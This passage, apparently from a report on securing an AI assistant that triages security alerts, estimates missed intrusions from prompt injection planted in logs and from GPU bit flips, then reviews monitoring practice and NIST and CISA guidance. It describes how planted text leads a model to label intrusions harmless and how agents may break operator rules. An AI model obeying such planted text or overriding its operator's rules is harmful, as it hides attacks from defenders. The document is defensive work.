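At the accidental rate, flips would cause an average of 0.002 missed intrusions per month, but the misses would be clustered. The server would have one such flip in about 220 years and miss around five intrusions that week. The ByteDance rate is a minimum and mostly reflects faulty arithmetic, so it may not apply well to damaged cache blocks. But even a rate 100 times higher would cause only 0.2 missed intrusions per month, far fewer than injection would.

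An attacker who managed one undetected flip a week would cause about 23 missed intrusions a month, more than twice as many as prompt injection. The attacker would need a shared, vulnerable card, probably with ECC off.

The next table changes one input at a time. The last two rows assume one flip per month.

| Input | Range tried | Missed intrusions per month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intrusions with planted text | 0.5% to 50% | 1 to 99 |
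| Suppression rate | 2.5% to 68% | 0.75 to 20 |
| Undetected flips per month | 0.00038 to 4.3 | 0.002 to 23 |
| Harm rate | 0.31% to 7.3% | 0.4 to 10 |
| Requests before reload | 2,000 to 60,000 | 0.8 to 23 |

The hardware estimate depends mostly on the frequency of undetected flips, and the highest value for that frequency is 11,000 times the lowest. The injection estimate depends mostly on the share of intrusions that include planted text. Both inputs are assumptions that more tests on the model wouldn't improve. The operator would learn more by finding out who can run code on the GPU and by searching several months of old logs for text addressed to a model. That search would miss believable explanations that don't look like instructions, so its result would be a minimum.

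### Choosing measures and a limit

A safeguard against both threats is often the best place to start. Suppose conventional detection rules send 70 per cent of real intrusions to an analyst whatever the model's verdict. The monthly estimate then falls from 9.9 to 3 for injection and from 23 to 7 for weekly flips. The reduction would be smaller if attackers planted text mainly in intrusions that the rules don't detect.

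Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support a verdict of "harmless" and forbidding it to recommend doing nothing unless software can check the evidence. A block damaged by a bit flip could affect only one-seventh as many requests if the operator restarted the server every day instead of every week.

The operator should repeat the tests with each defence in place, because a defence can make one kind of attack more successful. In Pandey and Bhujang's triage test, fixed answers made false claims of authority more successful.

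The limit also determines how large the test must be. If the operator accepts at most one missed intrusion per month from injection, and 5 per cent of 600 monthly intrusions carry planted text, the suppression rate can be no higher than 1 in 30, or 3.3 per cent. By the 3/n rule, 90 independent trials without a success would be enough to show this. If half of the intrusions carried planted text, the highest acceptable rate would be 0.33 per cent and the test would need 900 trials. An operator unsure how many intrusions carry planted text should plan for the larger test.

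If the assistant fails, it can still be useful with fewer permissions. For example, it could sort alerts by urgency but not close them.

### Monitoring and retesting

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving from one-off security checks to continuous monitoring and updating for AI systems. *Chasing Shadows* gives a more practical reason to do this by showing that a new version of the same model can behave very differently.

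The operator should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model version, number format, system prompt, filters or tools. It should also reassess the hardware whenever the GPU, its driver or the way it is shared changes. With a hosted model, the operator should request a fixed version if the provider offers one, because otherwise the model may change without notice.

Between full tests, the operator can detect sudden changes by running a small set of alerts with known answers. If the operator runs 20 such alerts with planted text every day and the suppression rate rises to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one fails on the first day is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). If the rate rises to only 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent a day, so the first failure would take five or six days on average. The operator should also monitor memory errors, GPU resets, output length and the share of alerts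 labelled harmless.

According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. It also found that incidents can be hard to reproduce, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Records should therefore include the full prompt, model version, sampling settings and every tool call. An operator who suspects a bit flip should compare the weights and cached blocks with clean copies before reloading the model, because reloading destroys the evidence.

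### What official guidance asks for

The US guidance described here is voluntary, and several of the documents were still drafts in November 2026. Newer documents often say "super intelligence (SI)" where older ones say AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to use the new term, so the change doesn't limit the guidance to exceptionally capable systems.

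NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is the latest final edition of the taxonomy. It classifies attacks and defences but doesn't set a pass mark. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), or the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. A SOC assistant belongs to the first two areas. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as reviewing comments in mid-November 2026.

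In October 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with NIST and the National Security Agency. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The practices include restricting and monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting and reporting incidents.

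These practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules without being told to by the operator or an adversary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. Read literally, the definition could include an agent that breaks a rule because of an accidental bit flip. The recommended controls would still help against both prompt injection and accidental bit flips.

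NIST has also drafted guidance on the security of AI data centres, Special Publication 800-239. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility for shared facilities among data-centre operators, their customers and model owners. The article also warns that contracts can make voluntary NIST guidance binding, as they have with other NIST publications for federal contractors.

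Two non-government catalogues can help an operator choose tests. MITRE ATLAS collects techniques and real cases of attacks on AI systems. In one case, cited in NIST's taxonomy, attackers submitted altered copies of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of risks for language-model applications and put prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. Neither catalogue has legal force. Both change over time, so the operator should record which edition it used.

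None of this guidance appears to offer a single assessment that covers both hardware faults and planted text. The 2025 taxonomy mentions both Rowhammer and indirect prompt injection, but it presents Rowhammer as a way to steal a model rather than to change its answers. NIST's announcement of the new draft and its project page for the Cyber AI Profile don't mention memory faults, though the full drafts may.

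Future incident-response guidance may bring the two closer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. Planted text would presumably come under the first and an accidental flip under the second. A SOC that finds an intrusion wrongly labelled harmless may not know at first whether planted text or an accidental flip caused the error.
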